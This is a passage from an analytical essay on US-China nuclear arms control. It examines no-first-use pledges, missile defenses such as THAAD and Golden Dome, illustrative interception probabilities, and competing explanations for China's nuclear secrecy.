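The American objection about allies would hold even if everyone believed China's pledge. Japan and South Korea count on the possibility that the United States would use nuclear weapons to stop a conventional attack on them. The Americans said a US no-first-use pledge would shake both countries' confidence, and that probably no amount of reassurance could make up for it. They also warned that it might lead to the spread of nuclear weapons in the region.

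Yao accepts that this constraint is real. She writes that allied opposition was one reason the Obama administration did not adopt a "sole purpose" policy, under which the United States would keep nuclear weapons only to deter or answer a nuclear attack. By contrast, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from the State Council Information Office, says China has never provided a nuclear umbrella for another country or deployed nuclear weapons abroad. China can therefore make the pledge without alarming allies.

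Chinese participants in the early rounds grudgingly acknowledged that the American nuclear umbrella was useful, because it removed the need for Japan and South Korea to build nuclear weapons. By 2013 the Americans noticed more hostility. In 2015 the Chinese complained that the umbrella encouraged Japan to behave "recklessly" and advised Washington to put its relationship with China ahead of its alliances.

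Santoro and Gromoll conclude that a wish to weaken those alliances may explain China's interest in a pledge better than its stated reasons do. The timing doesn't fit this very well, because China had already made a joint no-first-use pledge one of its official conditions in 1995, and its experts were asking for one while they still saw some good in the umbrella. Beijing would probably welcome weaker alliances, but it had other reasons to want the pledge.

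The Americans also weakened their own case by explaining that the United States was much more likely to use other means before "going nuclear". If so, the first-use option adds little to the actual defense of Japan, and its value depends mostly on what Tokyo and Beijing believe about it. The option could matter more in a war the United States was losing, and China's growing conventional strength makes such a war easier to imagine.

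At least one misunderstanding about the American position remained after years of explanation. Yao lists as a point of agreement that the United States would use nuclear weapons only "as a last resort and in extreme circumstances". But according to Santoro and Gromoll, the Americans had specifically said that their policy was not one of last resort.

### Doubts about China's own pledge

China officially promises not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances". Most Chinese participants repeated this, but some thought China could not keep the pledge during a campaign of precise conventional strikes against its nuclear forces.

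If A destroys ten of B's 20 missiles with conventional weapons on the first day, B can keep its no-first-use pledge and wait, perhaps until it has only two left, or it can break the pledge while it still has ten. Chinese strategists told the Americans they expected that China would have to retaliate "with all it had" against American cities if the United States attacked its strategic forces or command centers with nuclear or conventional weapons. If the American attack were purely conventional, that retaliation would be nuclear first use.

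Some Chinese also raised the question of whether no-first-use would apply to Taiwan. Beijing considers the island part of China, so in its view a nuclear weapon used there would not be used against another country. Santoro and Gromoll call the question "bizarre but appropriate".

These doubts had reached China's leaders by 2008, when the Americans learned of the high-level review that kept the pledge. In Roberts's account of the decision, American military developments were putting pressure on China's small force, and the leaders chose to respond first by improving the quality of their weapons. They thought a large increase in numbers would contradict China's claim to be rising peacefully.

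A country can improve its weapons instead of building more. In the example, B got five missiles through A's defense by building up to 100. It could also get five through with its original 20 if it made them mobile and half survived, since A's defense can stop only five of the ten. The Chinese experts also disagreed about how much retaliation was enough. One view was that China had to be able to "rain thousands" of nuclear weapons on the United States, and another was that deterrence needed only some uncertainty about whether a single one would get through.

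The review is good evidence that China's leaders took the pledge seriously. They knew its military disadvantages and kept it anyway, when dropping it or adding conditions would have been easier than redesigning the force. The review is weaker evidence about the present, because China has since chosen the large increase in nuclear forces that its leaders rejected in 2008.

Yao writes that after several rounds the Americans stopped questioning whether China's no-first-use policy was authentic, though they still doubted that it would hold in extreme circumstances. This was a limited concession, since China would have little reason to break the pledge in any other circumstances. But a pledge that might fail in a war can still restrain what a country builds in peacetime, and Yao's claim that the pledge shapes China's nuclear force is mostly about peacetime.

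### The changing price of arms control

China's official conditions for joining arms control became harder to meet, and then less specific. In 1982 it asked the superpowers to halve their arsenals, and it called for deeper cuts in 1988 and again in 1995. The 1995 terms also included an end to missile defenses and a joint no-first-use pledge. Since then China has said that it will join "when conditions are ripe".

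The timing of China's demands looks bad for China. In a chapter of Santoro's *Next Steps for the US-China Strategic Nuclear Relationship* (2022), David Logan writes that the American stockpile stayed above 20,000 warheads from 1960 until 1990, then halved to 10,000 in four years. By 1994 the United States had made the cut that China asked for in 1982, but a year later China asked for much more.

But if China had 250 warheads in the mid-1990s, the American cuts only reduced the American lead from 80:1 to 40:1, which would not have made a Chinese planner feel much safer. The 1995 terms also addressed China's real problem more directly than the 1982 terms did. Missile defenses and an American first strike threatened China's ability to retaliate, and halving the two largest arsenals would not have removed either danger.

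The later vagueness is harder to defend. Santoro takes "ripe" to mean that American and Russian numbers must come down closer to China's. At the 2016 round, Chinese participants said the military had been told to work out how low those numbers must fall before China could negotiate. This counts against simple bad faith, because a government that never intended to join would have little use for such a figure. Santoro and Gromoll do not report that the military arrived at a figure. The Chinese also said that meaningful negotiations would have to include India, Pakistan and Israel, which would make an agreement nearly impossible.

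China's position is also contradictory. In the early rounds, China's experts said the size of the American arsenal did not trouble them, since a few surviving missiles were enough to deter an attack. Officially, China refuses to negotiate because the arsenals are so unequal. In March 2026, People's Daily's *Who is undermining guardrails of nuclear arms control?* demanded "parity in scale and parity in responsibility" as the basis for talks. China also says it does not seek parity, so the United States would have to cut its arsenal to China's level to meet this condition.

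The record therefore fits a government that wanted to avoid limits on a vulnerable force and demanded far more than the superpowers were likely to concede. It could have done this without lying about its reasons. But if the inequality between arsenals is the true reason, China should become more willing to negotiate as the gap closes. The ratio has already fallen to roughly 8:1, and much of the recent change comes from the growth of China's own arsenal.

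So far Beijing has moved very little. In February 2026 its foreign ministry told Secretary of State Rubio that the arsenals were not comparable, according to Infobae's *China ve "injusto e irracional" exigir a Pekín participar en las conversaciones* (2026). A month later a defense ministry spokesman said that substantial American cuts would "create conditions" for other countries to join, according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to fulfill responsibility for nuclear disarmament* (2026). He restated China's no-first-use policy but did not ask for an American pledge. The main sign of flexibility is Xi's statement at Shenzhen in November, which left out the usual demand for deep cuts first.

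### A treaty proposal and the American answer

In July 2024, the same month it suspended official arms control talks with Washington, China formally proposed that the five recognized nuclear powers negotiate a treaty on "mutual no-first-use of nuclear weapons", or at least issue a political statement. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs set out the proposal in a two-page paper, *No-first-use of Nuclear Weapons Initiative* (2024), which it submitted to a meeting of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's members.

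The offer shows that China is willing to sign a nuclear agreement without waiting for American and Russian cuts. Signing would require little change from China, which already has a no-first-use policy and has no allies under a nuclear umbrella. The United States would have to change its policy and persuade its allies to accept the change. A five-power treaty would also need the consent of Russia, Britain and France.

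According to China Daily's *Working paper on no-first-use of weapons policy calls on nations to match*, each nuclear power would promise not to use nuclear weapons first "against another state". This wording leaves open an old question from the dialogue about whether Beijing would consider Taiwan another state.

China repeated its position in the November 2025 white paper, calling its nuclear policy the most "stable, consistent and predictable" of any nuclear power's. It also told nuclear powers to abandon deterrence based on first use and to rely less on nuclear weapons in their "collective security policies", which in practice means American alliances. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) calls the white paper the most definitive statement of Chinese nuclear policy in some 20 years, but finds that it gives only a limited explanation of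 the buildup. This omission is serious because, if the pledge limits the size of China's force, Beijing should be able to explain why the same pledge now requires a much larger one.

The new nuclear guidance described in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (August 2026) moves American policy further from a no-first-use pledge. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, has said the United States will focus on "rationally employable, limited options" to manage escalation in a conventional war between great powers. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, quotes him as an example of nuclear powers choosing deterrence over cooperation.

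Chinese analysts can cite this as proof that they were right to ask for a pledge. Zhao writes that Washington's main aim toward China is to deter *Chinese* first use. American strategists expect that Beijing would threaten nuclear escalation if it were losing a conventional war, whatever it has promised. Each government is preparing for the other to use nuclear weapons first. China again listed its no-first-use initiative among its papers for the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which ended without an agreed document.

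### Testing the condition with a smaller offer

Washington has never offered China part of what it asked for, so nobody knows whether China's demand for no-first-use is a real condition for talks or an excuse to avoid them. A useful offer would protect China's ability to retaliate while preserving the American promise to defend Japan and South Korea. The United States could acknowledge mutual vulnerability and promise never to use nuclear weapons first against China's nuclear forces, while keeping the option of using them against an invasion of an ally. In return, China would begin regular official talks and say whether its own no-first-use pledge covers Taiwan and conventional attacks on its missiles.

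Such an offer has two problems. A president who used a nuclear weapon against an invasion fleet would expect Chinese retaliation and might badly want to destroy China's missiles first. The promise would also leave out conventional strikes, which also worried the Chinese. Experts tried to draft a wider promise in 2014 but could not agree on one.

But China's answer would be informative. If its main concern is the survival of its nuclear force, it should accept the terms or try to improve them. If it insists on a full pledge that also covers a war over Taiwan, it mainly wants freedom to use its conventional forces. If it replies that the two arsenals are still too unequal, disagreement over no-first-use was never what kept it from negotiating. A single refusal could be a reaction to a recent event, such as a new arms sale to Taiwan, so Washington would have to leave the offer open long enough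 for relations to improve.

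## Missile defense: could technical exchange settle the dispute?

Santoro and Gromoll describe missile defense as a "preeminent" Chinese concern throughout the dialogue, and a no-first-use pledge would have left American interceptors in place. Experts could hope to make progress on the subject because radar range and interceptor speed are matters of physics, and because American scientists had argued about missile defense with Soviet scientists in the 1960s with some apparent success.

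In the early rounds, Roberts recalls, the Americans explained the stabilizing benefits of missile defense. The Chinese warned that defenses lead the other side to build more missiles, the same warning American scientists had once given Moscow.

### A small defense against a weakened force

A defense too small to stop a full attack can still stop the few missiles that survive a first strike, as the example of countries A and B showed. An illustrative calculation, which assumes that interceptors sometimes miss, shows how much this could matter to China.

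Suppose China has 50 warheads that can reach the United States, which has 44 interceptors. If China fires all 50 first, at least six get through even if every interceptor hits. Now suppose the United States strikes first and destroys 90% of the warheads, leaving five. It fires four interceptors at each, and each interceptor has an independent 50% chance of a hit. A warhead gets through only if all four miss, which has a probability of 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. The chance that the defense stops all five is 0.9375⁵, or about 72%, so the chance that at least one gets through is about 28%.

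Without a defense, all five would arrive. A 28% chance of losing a city might still deter any sane president, but the United States has used only 20 of its 44 interceptors. If it fires the other 24, the chance falls to about 1%.

| Warheads that survive the first strike | Interceptors fired at each | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 28% |
| 5 | 8 or 9 | about 1% |
| 11 | 4 | 51% |
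| 25 | 1 or 2 | over 99% |
| 100 | 4 at 11 of them, none at the other 89 | certain (at least 89 do) |

If 100 warheads survived, the defense would make little difference. Firing one interceptor at each of 44 warheads would stop more of them, about 22 on average, but about 78 would arrive. To have 100 survive, China would need 1,000 warheads if it lost 90% of them, or 200 if it lost half.

The starting numbers are close to real ones. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) estimated that around 2010 about 50 of China's land-based missiles could reach the continental United States. By the end of 2017, the United States had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. *The Challenge of a Rising, Nuclear-Armed China* (Ellis, 2025) cites a Pentagon assessment that China has around 400 intercontinental missiles, and a US commission's figure of nearly 100 that can reach the continental United States.

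The 90% and the 50% are assumptions, and the example leaves out a good deal, including decoys. If each of the five surviving missiles also releases three decoys that look like warheads, the defense faces 20 objects and can fire only about two interceptors at each. The chance that at least one warhead gets through rises from 1% to about 76%.

Interceptors may also fail together. If they share a design flaw, firing four is not much better than firing one. In the extreme case, they either all work or all fail, with equal probability, so there is a 50% chance that all five warheads arrive. The calculation also leaves out factors that would hurt China. Some of its missiles might fail at launch, and a first strike might cut off the leaders who have to give the order to launch.

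### Wu's estimates of what would survive

In *Living with Uncertainty* (2020), Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University modeled China's ability to retaliate after hypothetical first strikes by the Soviet Union in 1984 and the United States in 2000 and 2010. He found that Chinese retaliation was "far from assured" in all three cases, and concluded that China has a very low standard for an effective deterrent.

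In *Certainty of Uncertainty*, Wu describes China's nuclear strategy as "first strike uncertainty". China can deter an attack even if it isn't sure it could retaliate, as long as the attacker has enough doubt about whether a first strike would prevent retaliation. A thin missile defense is a particular problem because a few interceptors can remove much of that doubt.

But Wu's results make the danger look less urgent. If China felt safe for decades with poor odds of retaliating, a modest American defense might not have changed much. Wu's summary of the same research (2019) attributes the poor odds partly to China's choice to put political control of its weapons ahead of their survival. He considers it highly unlikely that the United States could push China's deterrent below its 2010 level, since China has the money and technology to respond. In the example, China could raise its chance of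 retaliating from 1% to 51% by expanding from 50 warheads to 110.

Chinese participants also told the Americans that China would not like an arms race but, unlike the Soviet Union, could afford one.

### Interceptors at sea

The Chinese objected to the silo-based interceptors in Alaska and California, and also to the missile defenses that the United States and Japan had on ships for use against shorter-range missiles. In 2011, Chinese participants gave formal presentations concluding that the ship-based defenses could, in certain circumstances, threaten China as much as the silo-based interceptors did. American experts thought those circumstances extremely unlikely. The Chinese later singled out a new version of the ship-based interceptor, the SM-3 Block IIA, which they said might work against China's intercontinental missiles and even its submarine-launched ones.

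The Chinese had a point on the narrow technical question. In November 2020, eight months after the dialogue ended, an American destroyer shot down a target built to resemble an intercontinental missile with a Block IIA interceptor. But one successful test does not show that the interceptor would work in a war, when the ships would have to be in the right place and the missiles might carry decoys. The Americans may well have been right that the Chinese scenario was unlikely.

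But the Americans were judging what the ships would probably do, while the Chinese wanted to know what the ships could do if Washington decided to use them against China. Washington could move the ships and buy more interceptors.

### The radar in South Korea

Cossa and colleagues noted that the Chinese did not emphasize missile defense at the Beijing round of February 2015, though both sides wanted to discuss it at the next round. The subject became much more heated over THAAD (Terminal High Altitude Area Defense), an American system that shoots down missiles near the end of their flight. Washington and Seoul agreed in July 2016 to deploy it in South Korea against North Korean missiles.

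THAAD's interceptors could not reach a Chinese missile on its way to the United States, but the Chinese were worried about THAAD's radar. They told the Americans that it could give earlier warning when China launched a mobile missile. Wu (2015) had already identified a second concern, that the radar could help the defenses of the American homeland tell warheads from decoys. A light decoy and a heavy warhead follow the same path in space, which makes it hard to aim an interceptor at the right one. A radar near China might make them easier to tell apart, which in the example could reduce China's chance of retaliating from 76% back to 1%.

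Wu also proposed deploying only THAAD's interceptors and connecting them to Green Pine, a radar that South Korea already used. The interceptors don't need the American radar to identify decoys, because they hit missiles as they come down, after the atmosphere has screened out the decoys. South Korea would still get its defense, and China would not have to worry about the American radar.

The US government offered China an official technical briefing on THAAD, and China declined. Participants in the unofficial dialogue did get a briefing. The Chinese participants asked so many specific questions that Santoro and Gromoll thought the group had studied the system in depth beforehand. They mainly wanted to know how quickly the radar could switch between its two modes, one that guides THAAD's own interceptors and one that detects distant launches and can pass the data to other defenses. They also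 asked how many THAAD batteries it would take to defend South Korea, and how the batteries would work with South Korea's own defenses.

Beijing passed up an official briefing on THAAD, as it had one on the 2010 Nuclear Posture Review. It may have feared that attending the THAAD briefing would look like accepting the deployment. The unofficial meeting offered the information without that risk.

The briefing changed little. The first parts of the THAAD battery reached South Korea in March 2017, the month of the angry argument at the Washington meeting. The Americans could only repeat that the system's technical limits kept it from threatening China's deterrent. The Chinese still believed that Washington had forced THAAD on the South Koreans, and some thought China was its main target. Beijing punished South Korea economically for accepting the system.

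Dunn regards THAAD as a missed opportunity for both countries to explore ways to reassure China about the system. Wu's proposal would have been a good place to start. American, Chinese and South Korean experts could have worked together on the engineering question of whether THAAD's interceptors could work well with a different radar.

### Why American assurances failed

Washington routinely gave the assurance that its homeland defenses were too small to stop the large-scale strikes that Russia and China could launch. Chinese analysts told the Americans that this did not address their concern, because China planned to retaliate with a small strike, using whatever weapons survived an attack. In the example, the assurance covered a strike of 50 warheads, but China was worried about whether five would get through.

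A second problem was that the Americans were giving two messages. They said, in line with official policy, that the homeland defenses were for North Korea and Iran. They also said, on several occasions, that the defenses in Asia would protect American forces and allies from any missile, including Chinese ones. The two statements are consistent because they concern different systems, but Chinese officers were unwilling to separate them. "We are not idiots," they said, and they refused to believe that the defenses in East Asia were only for North Korea.

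The Americans also would not say how much missile defense would be enough. They warned that further North Korean tests would lead to more American defenses in the region, and urged China to pressure Pyongyang. The warning proved accurate. In 2013, citing North Korea, the Pentagon announced that it would increase its silo-based interceptors from 30 to 44. But the warning also meant that the size of the American defense depended on North Korea's behavior, which China could not control.

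China suggested that the United States commit to missile defenses of low effectiveness in return for China keeping its own buildup restrained. Santoro and Gromoll thought it would be hard to persuade Washington, which had little or no interest in a formal limit.

The United States had not decided what it wanted either, so an American briefer could not have given an honest answer about its aims. Glaser and Fetter (2016) ask whether it should try to keep and improve its "damage-limitation" capability against China, meaning its ability to reduce the harm China could do in a nuclear war. They consider this choice central to American nuclear strategy and note that it had received little public attention. They also quote a Chinese reaction to Washington's silence on mutual vulnerability: if the United States could not answer so simple a question, "something must be seriously wrong in the relationship".

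### From the 1972 treaty to Golden Dome

The Chinese had a recent example of how quickly American policy could change. In December 2001, President George W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, citing the danger from terrorists and hostile states with a few missiles. The treaty ended six months later. The United States placed its first interceptor in a silo in Alaska in July 2004, three months after the first round of the dialogue in Beijing.

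Chinese experts also expected the technology to improve. Li and Wu wrote in 2024 that American damage-limitation programs had lasted for decades despite interruptions and had advanced mainly in quality rather than numbers. Because these programs included submarine hunting and radar that could help find China's mobile missiles by tracking ground vehicles, a count of interceptors would leave out much of what worried Chinese experts.

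In January 2025 President Trump ordered a much larger defense, now called Golden Dome, against missiles from "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries". The order included interceptors in space that could hit a missile soon after launch, before it releases its warheads and decoys. That May, Trump said the system would cost about $175 billion and be working before the end of his term. Congress provided roughly $25 billion in July, and by the end of the year the Space Force was paying companies to develop prototypes of the interceptors, but the system was still far from working.

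Space-based interceptors would probably be most useful against a small attack. They orbit the earth, so only a few would be near China at any moment. China could overwhelm those few by launching many missiles at once, but a country with only five missiles left could not.

The American briefers described the policy of their time accurately, but their assurances now look worthless because the United States openly wants Golden Dome to stop missiles from major powers. The Chinese were right that the policy could change, though China may have helped to change it. China's arsenal grew a great deal between the end of the dialogue and Trump's order, and a larger Chinese force gives Americans a reason to want a larger defense. *Raising the Minimum* (Goldstein 2022) in turn lists American missile defense among the causes of the Chinese buildup.

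### China's own missile defenses

China announced its first test of an interceptor against a missile in mid-flight in January 2010, a year before its experts gave their presentations on the American and Japanese ships. It has announced several more tests since.

China can conduct these tests and still object to American missile defense without hypocrisy. A defense of 44 interceptors is dangerous to a country that may have five warheads left after a first strike, and almost irrelevant to one that would have hundreds left, many of them on submarines. A thin Chinese defense should worry India more than the United States, because India's arsenal is much smaller. But China's program makes it harder for Beijing to argue that missile defense is destabilizing in itself. Any agreement to limit defenses would also have to cover that program, and China would then have to explain it in more detail than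 it did in the dialogue.

### How much was a dispute about facts?

*Narrowing the U.S.-China Gap on Missile Defense* (Zhao 2020) argues that the two countries could help prevent an arms race by dispelling some of their misperceptions. Some of the disagreements were factual, and experts could have established how long the THAAD radar takes to change modes, how much it would help against decoys, and what an SM-3 Block IIA interceptor can hit. But the Chinese also doubted what the Americans told them about THAAD's limits, so an American briefing was a poor way to persuade them.

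Technical questions were the smaller part of the dispute. The Chinese participants were mainly asking how many interceptors the United States would have in ten years, whether it would turn its regional defenses against China, and whether a future president might combine them with a first strike. Nobody at the meetings knew, and agreeing on the radar's range would not have answered any of these questions. Golden Dome shows that the question about interceptor numbers was reasonable.

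Only limits on the defenses themselves could have addressed these questions. Even a treaty can end, as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did, but limits on the number of interceptors or the location of radars take time to undo, and other countries can see it happening. Such limits would have given China years of warning, which a briefing could not.

Without limits, China could make American intentions matter less by changing its own forces. *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (Cunningham and Fravel, 2015) describes how American capabilities could push China to enlarge its force, launch on warning of an attack, or plan for limited nuclear war. A larger force would make a thin defense nearly useless, as the example shows. The other two changes would make a war more likely to turn nuclear.

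A joint technical study would still have been worth doing, because it could have separated the questions that experts can answer from those they cannot. It would have needed Chinese data as well as American data, but China treated as secret how many missiles it had, how many it expected to survive an attack, and what decoys they carried.

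## Nuclear secrecy: the weaker side's protection or a lasting habit?

American participants came to see China's secrecy as the greatest obstacle to a useful dialogue, according to Santoro and Gromoll. They wanted China to disclose the number, type, location and planned growth of its nuclear weapons. Yao says they also asked about the budget and the "end state" of the arsenal, the point at which China would stop building.

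The Chinese participants answered that China was already open about its doctrine, including the no-first-use pledge, and deserved credit for it. They thought it improper for the Americans to press for more, and one compared them to a guest who asks to see the host's bedroom and then looks in the closets.

### How secrecy could protect a small force

The Chinese also had a military argument, which was much stronger than the one about manners. A country that promises not to use nuclear weapons first needs some of its missiles to survive an attack so that it can retaliate. Secrecy helps protect them, because an attacker that doesn't know how many missiles there are, or where, can't be sure what to aim at or whether it has hit everything.

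In the example of countries A and B, A destroys 18 of B's 20 missiles and can shoot down up to five more. Suppose A has found those 18 but doesn't know B's total. After its strike, A might face two missiles or ten. It has to allow for ten, so B gets some deterrence from missiles it doesn't have. If B had published its total, A would know that only two were left and that its defense could stop both.

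Hiding the locations of its missiles helps B more than hiding the total, because A can't reliably destroy missiles it can't find, while a secret total only leaves A unsure how many it has missed. Hiding the total also matters less as B's force grows. If B has 1,000 missiles and 100 survive, A can't stop them all even if it knows the exact number.

By 2010, Britain and France, whose arsenals were then about the size of China's, had both announced a ceiling on their warheads. They could do this more safely than China because they keep most of their weapons on submarines that are hard to find and are American allies themselves. Santoro and Gromoll found that such comparisons did not embarrass the Chinese at all.

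### How secrecy could backfire

The Americans argued that secrecy makes other countries plan for the worst, which can help create the threat the secretive country is worried about. Suppose country A's planners think country B could have from 20 to 100 missiles. If one in ten would survive a first strike, A has to prepare for ten, so it expands its defense from one that can stop five missiles to one that can stop ten. B now needs 110 missiles to get a single one through, instead of 60.

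The Chinese thought the stronger country should disclose first, because the weaker one has more to fear from hidden plans. Roberts recalls that in the early rounds they also complained that the United States was less open than it claimed, because it would not say how much missile defense would be enough or whether it accepted mutual vulnerability. The complaint was fair, but by China's own standard, disclosing doctrine was a poor substitute for disclosing numbers. Doctrine is a statement of intent, and China's experts judged American missile defense by capability rather than intent.

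Santoro and Gromoll conclude that Beijing knowingly accepted a higher risk of miscalculation to protect its ability to retaliate. This is a reasonable choice for a government that fears a disarming strike more than a war by mistake.

### Who goes first

The Chinese said they could disclose more once the two countries trusted each other. The Americans said trust would come from disclosure, and that China's silence made many people in Washington think it was hiding something important.

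The Americans suggested trust and openness could develop together. Washington had not trusted Moscow during the Cold War and would have wanted inspections even if it had. In later rounds, several Chinese participants said China might accept "structured verification" more easily than general openness. They meant checks limited to the items that a specific agreement covers. For example, an agreement on one type of missile might let inspectors count those missiles at agreed bases without learning anything about the rest of the force. Both countries would open their bases under the same rules, so neither would have to go first.

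Inspections also had a political attraction, because Beijing could present them as its part of a three-way agreement with the United States and Russia, which would look less like giving in to American pressure. Santoro and Gromoll think that inspections could produce at least as much useful information as general openness.

But the Chinese had doubts about inspection too. Countries also monitor treaties with their own satellites and sensors, and the Chinese felt that the United States had a large advantage in this kind of monitoring. A bigger difficulty is that structured verification requires an agreement, and China refused to negotiate one. Even with verification, the two sides would have needed enough trust to start negotiating.

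### Three explanations

China's participants gave reasons for secrecy that fit three different explanations, and each leads to a different forecast.

One possible reason for China's nuclear secrecy is its weakness. Roberts expects China to accept formal arms control only after the United States and Russia make much deeper cuts and China feels that disclosure would not endanger its forces. If weakness is the reason, China should become more open as its force gets larger and harder to destroy, even if the United States offers nothing in return.

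Another explanation is habit. Some Chinese participants attribute their dislike of transparency to Chinese culture. A more specific version is that the Communist Party and the military keep secrets routinely, and that officials risk more by revealing information than by withholding it. If so, China would probably stay secretive however strong it becomes, even about information that wouldn't help an attacker.

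The third explanation is bargaining. Li argues that transparency is only a tool for reaching stability and should not be the objective of a dialogue. He wants the two countries to trade assurances instead, as in his proposal for asymmetrical strategic stability. If Beijing is withholding information in order to trade it, Beijing would probably disclose more when it gets something it wants.

The growth of China's arsenal has so far counted against the idea that China is secretive because it is the weaker side. In the last years of the dialogue, Chinese experts said that the buildup did not affect their case for secrecy. "China isn't ready," they told the Americans. The arsenal has since roughly doubled, to about 620 warheads by an estimate cited in Mint, but China still publishes no total. Defenders of the weakness explanation can answer that China is still building, that a country may have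 most to hide while it is catching up, and that Golden Dome has made the threat worse. But this answer becomes less convincing each year that the force grows and the secrecy stays the same.

### The Soviet precedent

The Americans pointed out that even the secretive Soviet Union had accepted inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. The treaty abolished a class of American and Soviet missiles, and experts widely regarded its monitoring as the most intrusive in any arms control agreement. The Chinese replied that Moscow could accept inspections because it had nuclear parity with Washington, which China lacked.

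The dates don't support the Chinese reply very well. The Soviet Union had reached rough parity by the 1970s but did not accept inspections of this kind until well over a decade later. By then it had a new leader, Gorbachev, who had already let American seismologists set up stations near the Soviet test site. The treaty also removed American missiles from Europe that could have reached Soviet territory within minutes. Parity may have been necessary, but a change of leadership and a good bargain fit the timing at least as well.

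The Chinese were also ignoring their own military dictionary, which defines parity as mutual vulnerability. By that definition, China could safely accept inspections once it was confident it could retaliate. If parity means equal numbers, China may never reach it, since it says it doesn't want to.

### What China has been willing to show

Hu Side's briefing on the modernization of China's arsenal is the best evidence from the dialogue that China could relax its nuclear secrecy. Yao calls the briefing "comprehensive and substantive", and Hu, a former head of China's nuclear weapons laboratory, is very unlikely to have given it to Americans without permission.

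The Chinese delegations kept the size of the arsenal, which the Americans most wanted to know, secret throughout, so Hu probably explained what China was building and why without giving totals. We can infer little from one briefing by a very senior scientist about what an ordinary officer could disclose, but the briefing is hard to reconcile with a fixed habit of telling foreigners nothing.

The laboratory visits of the early 1990s are even harder to reconcile with the habit explanation, and they also count against the weakness explanation, because China allowed them when its nuclear force was much smaller and more vulnerable than it is now. The lasting Chinese complaint that Washington did not open its own test site in return fits best with the view that China was using access to bargain. However, a laboratory tour doesn't show an attacker where the missiles are, so even a weak country could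 risk allowing one.

China has also accepted some international monitoring. Its participants told the Americans that they had considerable experience of implementing multilateral treaties, notably the nuclear test ban. China hosts stations in the treaty's worldwide network, which monitors for explosions and samples the air for radioactive particles. This is a mild form of structured verification, because the stations can detect a nuclear test but can't count warheads. But neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty, and it has never entered into force, so no country can yet demand an inspection under it.

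### A missile launch and an accusation

On July 6, 2026, a Chinese submarine fired a long-range missile with a dummy warhead into the South Pacific. *China conducts flight test of nuclear-capable missile in the Pacific* (Zhao Lei, 2026) calls it the first such test China had made public in nearly four decades. The navy said it had informed "relevant countries" in advance. The Chinese ambassador called Papua New Guinea's foreign minister, according to *China says successfully conducted test missile launch in Pacific Ocean* (Geo News, 2026). New Zealand said China had informed Pacific nations two hours before the launch. *US leads international concern after China test-fires missile into Pacific* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that it was unclear whether China had told the United States.

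Washington asked Beijing to commit to giving regular notice of all long-range missile and space launches. The State Department said the other four recognized nuclear powers had already made such commitments (Khaliq and Gokce 2026, *China 'successfully' tests strategic missile from submarine over Pacific Ocean*).

China's announcement gave the launch time to the minute but did not name the missile. Taiwan identified it as a JL-2. Jeffrey Lewis, an American expert on China's arsenal, thought it was the newer JL-3, according to the Slovenian report *Kitajska v Tihem oceanu uspešno preizkusila raketo z jedrske podmornice* (2026). Lewis also said China used to test its long-range missiles much less often than other countries but now seemed willing to accept the political consequences of testing more.

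A public launch helps deterrence by showing other countries that the missile works, without revealing where the submarines patrol. China may therefore be opening up where openness makes it look stronger, as the weakness explanation predicts. The lack of regular notice to the United States is harder to explain this way, because a warning about a test launch would not help anyone destroy China's missiles. China and Russia have had an agreement since 2009 to notify each other of ballistic missile launches, so Beijing is evidently able to give such notice. It may want something from Washington in return, or it may give regular notice only to countries it trusts.

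The United States accuses China of conducting a secret nuclear test in June 2020. China denies it, and the dispute shows the harm that secrecy can do. According to CNN, the US says China used "decoupling", setting off the explosion in an empty cavern to muffle the shock. To test ways of detecting this, the US nuclear weapons agency set off a 16-ton non-nuclear explosion under the Nevada desert in the week before CNN's October 6 report. It was the second in a series of experiments that imitate the alleged Chinese test.

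If the Americans are right, China hid a test from the monitoring system whose implementation it had cited as experience, and its record on the test ban is much weaker evidence of openness. If they are wrong, China cannot easily prove it while its test site stays closed. An American official told CNN that the administration was working on a way to verify that no low-yield tests were taking place at nuclear sites, and might present it to the five powers later in the year. China's response would help show whether it is willing to accept structured verification.

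### The offer of site visits

CNN reported in 2026 that China, surprisingly, was the first to raise the idea of reciprocal visits to nuclear sites. One source said Chinese officials had brought it up in meetings with Americans earlier that year. The two sides discussed visits to the US Department of Energy's national laboratories and their Chinese equivalents, and the source said Washington would be open to discussing test sites. The talks were informal and preliminary.

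Paul Dean, a former senior arms control official at the State Department, said such visits would be extremely valuable for building confidence. Another former official suspected that the Chinese were putting out "good feelers" before a summit. Gerald Brown, a former State Department intelligence analyst, argued that Beijing has tended to use nuclear talks to win concessions on Taiwan. If he is right, the bargaining explanation is correct but gives Americans little reason for hope, because Washington may refuse to make those concessions.

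The visits would also let both countries keep their main secrets. Mint points out that neither would have to disclose the full size of its arsenal or where it keeps its weapons. Guancha, a Chinese news site, presented the idea as a way to build trust, unrelated to joining three-way disarmament talks, and noted that Beijing had not publicly responded to CNN's report. It added that in March China had shown envoys from nearly 20 countries around the "816" nuclear complex in Chongqing. The complex is retired, so China gave up very little secrecy by opening it.

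CNN's sources expected officials to discuss the visits further before Trump and Xi next met. The declaration from the Shenzhen summit in November, as Xinhua published it, does not mention site visits or transparency. Xi's own proposals there, as Kang reports them, would not require China to disclose anything about its forces. Working-level officials may still be considering visits, but the leaders did not publicly adopt the idea.

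### An observation that would separate the explanations

The disclosure to watch for is China's total number of warheads, or a ceiling like those Britain and France announced. Either figure would not help an attacker decide where to aim, and keeping it secret matters less to China's safety as its force grows. A visit to a Chinese laboratory would be welcome, but it would not show why China keeps its numbers secret, because China allowed such visits when it was much weaker.

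If China publishes a figure without an American concession once its buildup slows, weakness was probably the main reason for the secrecy. If it publishes one only in return for something, such as a limit on American interceptors, it was using secrecy to bargain. If it still refuses when its force is large and secure and the United States has made a serious offer, habit is the best remaining explanation.

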